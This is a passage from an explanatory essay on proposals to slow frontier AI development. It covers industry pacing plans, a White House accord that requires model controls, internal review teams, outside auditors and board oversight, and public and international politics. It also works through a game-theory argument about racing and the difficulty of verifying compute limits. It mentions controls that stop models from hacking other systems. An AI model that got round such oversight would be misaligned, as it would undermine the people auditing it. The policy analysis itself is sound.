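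Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Staff had been pressing for this too, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* describes.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

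1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun to work with such evaluators. Evaluators can help check a slowdown, but they don't cause one. The second step would slow progress, but Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

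David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted favourable regulation or publicity before the elections. The challenge is partly fair, because each company could have announced a slower schedule that day. But a company's refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence about its motives, because it can still sincerely prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

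Karpf makes a stronger objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would help the leader stay ahead, so Karpf doesn't want the industry to set its own rules.

Amodei restated his position in November, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of this but criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others will copy its good practices. He argues that the strategy also encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's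 speed.

### The White House accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement that doesn't slow anything directly. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

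- controls on the models during training and deployment, including controls that prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

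*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to have met. The companies haven't set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

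None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train or release models. They could still make a later slowdown easier, because an auditor already working inside a company could check whether it keeps to a limit. They might also cause delays if an auditor finds a serious problem and the board is willing to act on it.

### Voters, neighbours and foreign governments

The American public is more willing to slow down than its government is. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, 64% of American adults said developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until someone has proved it safe, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute's position may have influenced how it worded the questions, but the gap between 64% and 5% is very large.

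According to Berkowitz, members of Congress begged the Speaker in September to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. If a country passed such a law, the slowdown would still be voluntary in the sense used here, because people would have chosen it. Developers would also no longer have to trust each other to pause, at least within that country.

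Local opposition is already stopping some data center projects. But neighbours often object to a data center's use of electricity and water, and the developer may build it elsewhere. Trump supports rapid construction despite these concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If opposition reduced the growth of computing power by a tenth, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 7.8 months, by Whitfill and colleagues' formula.

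People who say a slowdown can't work usually point to China. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart. But the United States has also resisted international rules. China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation argued for "the rejection of global governance".

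The two governments have since moved a little closer. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Before the G20 summit planned for December, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but governments would need channels like it to settle disputes about an agreement to slow down.

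### Would both sides rather slow down?

The best-known case for slowing down is "Let's think about slowing down AI", a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts. She argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the option without examining it. She thought they had imagined only extreme measures, such as a worldwide ban, and overlooked smaller ones, such as persuading researchers to avoid the most dangerous work. She also questioned whether AI development is really an arms race, because winning is worthless if the winner's AI destroys everyone.

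An example shows when she is right. Suppose two countries each value being first to build advanced AI safely at 1, the other's doing so at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. If they go at the same speed, each has an equal chance of being first, but if only one races, it wins. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a winner that raced has a 40% chance. Each country's expected value is then:

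| | Other country slows down | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.675 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Each country does best to slow down if it expects the other to slow down, and to race otherwise. It therefore makes sense for each to promise to slow down if the other does, and a reliable way to check these promises could be enough to end the race.

If a winner that raced has only a 20% chance of causing a disaster, racing against a country that slows down is worth 0.8, more than the 0.675 from slowing down together. Each country will then race whatever it expects the other to do, and both will end up with 0.6. They would still be better off if both slowed down, but they would need penalties for cheating as well as trust. Penalties become necessary once the risk of disaster falls below 32.5%.

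Grace's argument about payoffs therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger. Her critics can reply that leaders who think the risk is small will race, even if she is right about its size. But beliefs can change, and incidents such as the one at OpenAI give governments evidence they didn't have in 2022. Amodei, for example, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

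### What waiting would cost

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

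The lives lost to a delay are a serious objection, but a lower risk of human extinction could outweigh them. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. People who think the chance of extinction is far below 0.1%, or that extra time wouldn't reduce it, can reasonably oppose the delay. Developers could also limit the harm by slowing only the training of more capable models, while hospitals and researchers kept using the ones they have.

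The other main drawback of slowing down is the risk of losing to a less careful country. The United States can use its lead to slow down, but it can also extend that lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions. The time a leader can gain by slowing down equals its lead, so controls that kept Chinese developers three months further behind would give American companies three more months. But such controls may make China less willing to sign the agreement that a longer slowdown would require.

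### Catching cheats

*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026) cites an expert who said that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

A 2025 proposal from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, shows how strict an agreement might have to be. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Governments would track AI chips, including clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, and check what their owners used them for.

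MIRI's proposal would also ban research that could make such limits useless. If efficiency tripled every year, then in less than three years developers could train a model as good as GPT-4 without exceeding the limit. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an idea with little equipment. The ban would also stop useful research.

An agreement can work if inspectors catch most cheats before they succeed. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would have a 72% chance of catching a project that takes a year, but only a 27% chance of catching one that takes three months. Better algorithms shorten such projects, so an agreement would be easier to enforce if governments made it before AI could do most of the research.
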